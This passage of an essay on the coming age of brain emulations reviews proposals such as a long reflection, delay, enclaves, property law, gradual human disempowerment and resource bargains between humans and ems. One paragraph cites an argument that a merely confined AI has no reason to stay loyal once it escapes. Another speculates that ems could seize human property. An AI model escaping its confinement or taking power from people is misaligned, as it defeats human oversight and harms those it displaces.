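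Stocker thinks humanity would have to make some of the largest decisions before the reflection could begin. People might need a world government to be safe from nuclear war and enhanced minds to think well enough, but they were supposed to use the reflection to decide whether to make such changes. He also argues that whoever broke the pause would benefit, for instance by being the first to settle the galaxy. People would have less reason to keep the pause if they expected someone else to break it.

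Goldstein and Salib add that an economy growing at 3 per cent a year becomes roughly 360 times as large in 200 years. A 200-year pause would therefore have to prevent even modest growth. *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* also raises the worry that restricting physical progress could make people less rational and less capable of moral progress.

Defenders of a long reflection can reply that most people before the Industrial Revolution lived in societies that changed very little, so a slow society is possible and not obviously unbearable. But those societies changed slowly because they had few ways to change faster, whereas people in a long reflection would have to leave powerful technologies unused for generations.

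Another reply is that the reflection could be short. Stocker considers whether powerful computers could do the thinking in a few days. Em philosophers running at a thousand times human speed could fit a century of debate into about five weeks, but people would then have to create ems before deciding whether to create them.

They would also have to decide what to do with the answer. Goldstein and Salib discuss a superintelligence that reflects on humanity's behalf and reaches conclusions that few humans accept. Forcing people to follow those conclusions would be illiberal, but trying to persuade them might fail. Goldstein and Salib also suggest that liberal societies have already been reflecting on their values for centuries. If so, it is unclear what a special period of long reflection would add. It could allow more time before irreversible steps, but only if somebody could stop everyone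 from taking them, which would require much the same power as preventing ems.

### Delay and a good start

A delay of ten or twenty years would be easier to arrange, because nobody would have to give up ems for good. *The Long (Self-)Correction* argues that humans aren't ready for extremely powerful technologies because they have no workable moral framework, are bad at long-term strategy and don't realise how bad they are. Fixing these flaws would probably take a long time, according to the paper, but a short delay could still be useful. Researchers could study emulated animals, and legislatures could decide what rights a copy has before companies had millions of copies.

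Delay gives people time to prepare, but they may waste it. It could also make the eventual change more sudden. If computers kept getting cheaper during a ban, companies could run far more ems on the day it ended than they could have when it began.

People could also try to influence how the em era begins. If most ems will be copies of about a thousand people, the choice of those people could matter more than most later laws. Governments could require companies to scan only adult volunteers who understand what copying involves, and could give every em the right to stop work and keep running at a slow speed. These rules would protect ems from some of the worst treatment without dictating their values. But the right to stop work would cost employers money, so they might move to countries without it, as they might to escape a minimum wage.

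Laws that help business would last longer. Employers would probably want laws against stealing minds, for example. Competition also wouldn't decide every legal question. A country that drives on the left gains nothing by switching to the right, and several very different legal codes might suit an em economy equally well. In such cases, the code people chose at the start could last a long time.

Affection might protect humans too. In *Eigenism*, Dan Hendrycks (2026) argues that people can't rely on control alone, because an AI that is only confined has no deep reason to stay loyal if it escapes. He proposes that a mind should value each individual's wellbeing in proportion to how much of the mind's own identity that individual carries. Under this rule, an AI that shared many unique memories with particular people would have a selfish reason to want them to flourish.

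The first ems would have such memories of their families without special engineering. But Hendrycks expects connectedness to fade as minds pass information through successive copies and updates. After a thousand years of experience, an em might care no more about its original's grandchildren than people today do about the descendants of a medieval cousin.

### Enclaves

People who can't change the main course of events may still be able to live differently somewhere. Assadi's example is the Andaman Islands in the Indian Ocean, where foragers kept their way of life long after farmers had taken over the mainland. Farmers couldn't reach the islands until ocean navigation improved, so distance was a very strong defence. Some islanders still live by foraging, but distance no longer protects them. The people of North Sentinel Island remain isolated partly because Indian law forbids outsiders to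 visit.

An enclave in an em world would probably depend on its neighbours' restraint in the same way. *Non-Malthusian Scenarios* suggests that strong defensive technology, or a threat of mutual destruction, might protect communities from competition. But ems would have good reason to disarm an enclave that could destroy their city, and they would have a thousand times as much subjective time to work out how.

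Enclaves protect a way of life only for the people inside them. They would suit someone who wants her language to survive, but not someone who thinks that ending a spur is killing, because trillions of spurs would still end outside. Enclaves can also be bad for children if parents can protect their own values by stopping their children from learning about the em world or leaving for it.

### Law instead of shared values

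Hanson thinks people should care less about what their successors value and more about whether they obey the law. In a post quoted in Foresight Institute's *Prefer Law To Values*, he compares humans living among far more capable robots to retirees choosing a country to live in. Retirees have few skills to offer, so they mostly want their neighbours to be "law-abiding enough to respect our property rights". He thinks humans could live comfortably for a long time, though not in a central role, if robots used the same law to keep the peace among themselves and with humans.

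Sharing a system of property law requires much less agreement than sharing values does. Traders with different religions can use the same courts, and humans who owned a forest could keep it even if ems thought it a waste of land. But property law does little for people who own nothing, and it leaves most ems working as hard as before.

Property rights might not hold once their owners were economically useless. Retired people today don't depend on the law alone, since they vote and many workers are their children. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues describe how humans might lose influence without anyone attacking them. In Goldstein and Salib's summary of the argument, AI could make human labour nearly worthless. A state funded by taxes on AI profits would then have little reason to represent its citizens, and markets might increasingly serve AI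 systems instead of people.

Goldstein and Salib answer that voters don't want to starve, so democracies would redistribute the gains, and people with money to spend would remain the economy's main customers. Kulveit and colleagues draw on research about *rentier states*, such as Gulf monarchies that live on oil and need little from their citizens. Goldstein and Salib object that the research concerns states with income from abroad, whereas citizens would own the AI and could refuse to pay taxes or threaten to stop production. They argue that even if one company owned all the AI, a majority of voters could tax it heavily or seize it. They think this would be stable as long as a small minority of voters generated most of the output.

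By the same reasoning, humans would be less safe among ems. Ems would be the majority and do nearly all the work, while the humans with capital would be a small minority living on investments. If ems could vote, the voters Goldstein and Salib expect to tax the rich would mostly be ems, and they would have good reason to tax humans. If ems couldn't vote, a few billion people would rule trillions of workers who could think much faster than humans, which would be hard to justify and probably hard to keep up. Goldstein and Salib acknowledge that AI voters who can easily reproduce could break democracy as it now works, and they think it would need new institutions.

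Humans might still be useful, however, because employers can gain by hiring someone who is worse at every task if better workers have more valuable things to do. Goldstein and Salib think this could keep human wages high, unless AI needs the same scarce resources as human life. Ems would need land and energy, and might bid up the price of both until human wages no longer covered the cost of living.

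Hanson expects ems to respect human property mainly because retired ems would depend on the same laws. But a government can rob one group and still protect everyone else's property. Nazi Germany confiscated the property of Jews while still enforcing contracts between other Germans. Ems could similarly seize what biological humans owned, if they were confident that retired ems' property wouldn't be seized next. Humans would be safer if they held their savings in the same funds as ems, because ems couldn't easily take the humans' savings without damaging their own. Even this would protect humans only while ems wanted to keep those funds.

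### Dividing resources between value systems

Groups with different values could also agree to divide resources and let each use its share as it likes. MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse discuss such deals in *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), another of the Better Futures essays. They doubt that most people will converge on the right values and act on them, but they think that people with different values might gain a great deal by trading. For example, nature lovers might want one particular planet left wild, while ems might want computing power and not care which planet it comes from. MacAskill and Moorhouse also warn that threats could ruin such deals. A group might threaten to create something that others hate unless they give in to its demands.

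Humans and ems would find it hard to keep a bargain even if both gained from it. Assadi gives the example of two countries that agree one of them would have a 60 per cent chance of winning a war. They could avoid the war by giving that country 60 per cent of the disputed resources, but those resources would make it stronger, and it might then demand the rest. Humans would be in the weaker country's position, facing an em economy that doubled every month. Humans would have the most bargaining power before ems existed, but companies would then have to negotiate on the ems' behalf, and ems might not feel bound by the result.

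Assadi suggests that the parties to a treaty could deposit money they would lose if they cheated, or jointly build robots to enforce the treaty. A 2015 programming contest shows how hard it can be to trust jointly built technology. Entrants had to write nuclear inspection software that looked honest to experts but let a country cheat. The winning program changed how much data it analysed, so that an object with very little nuclear material could pass as a weapon. A country could then get credit for dismantling weapons it had secretly kept. Fast ems would have far more time than humans to design such tricks.

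The first division of resources may not last either. MacAskill fears that whoever first reaches resources in space will keep them indefinitely. Goldstein and Salib reply that Standard Oil and U.S. Steel lost their early dominance, because trade moves resources to those who value them most and encourages people to invent substitutes. This eases the worry about monopolies, but trade might not protect wild planets. If ems could earn more from a planet than nature lovers could pay to protect it, the ems would tend to end up owning it.

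Even if everybody kept the bargain, people who spent their share would lose influence to those who reinvested it. Suppose humans and ems each started with half of all wealth. If ems doubled theirs every month, and humans spent enough that theirs doubled only every two months, humans would own about 1.5 per cent of the total after a year. They would be 64 times as rich as before and could still live very comfortably, but they would have lost most of their influence over what happened outside their own communities.

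People disagree about how much that would matter. Goldstein and Salib say that Carlsmith, in his 2025 talk *Can Goodness Compete?*, assumed a good future requires people with good values to have a decent amount of power. Goldstein and Salib disagree, because well-governed markets can satisfy people's preferences even if everyone is selfish. But they admit this is less reassuring if welfare depends on specific goods such as friendship or art. If ems stopped wanting friends, markets would stop providing time for friendship, and everyone's preferences might still be satisfied.

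People who want to keep such goods could compete as hard as everyone else until they were secure, and only then live by their values. Assadi mentions this strategy, which Carl Shulman and Paul Christiano have discussed. It would work only if their values survived the competition. For example, a community of ems that worked without a break for a thousand years so that it could later take a weekly day of rest might no longer want one.
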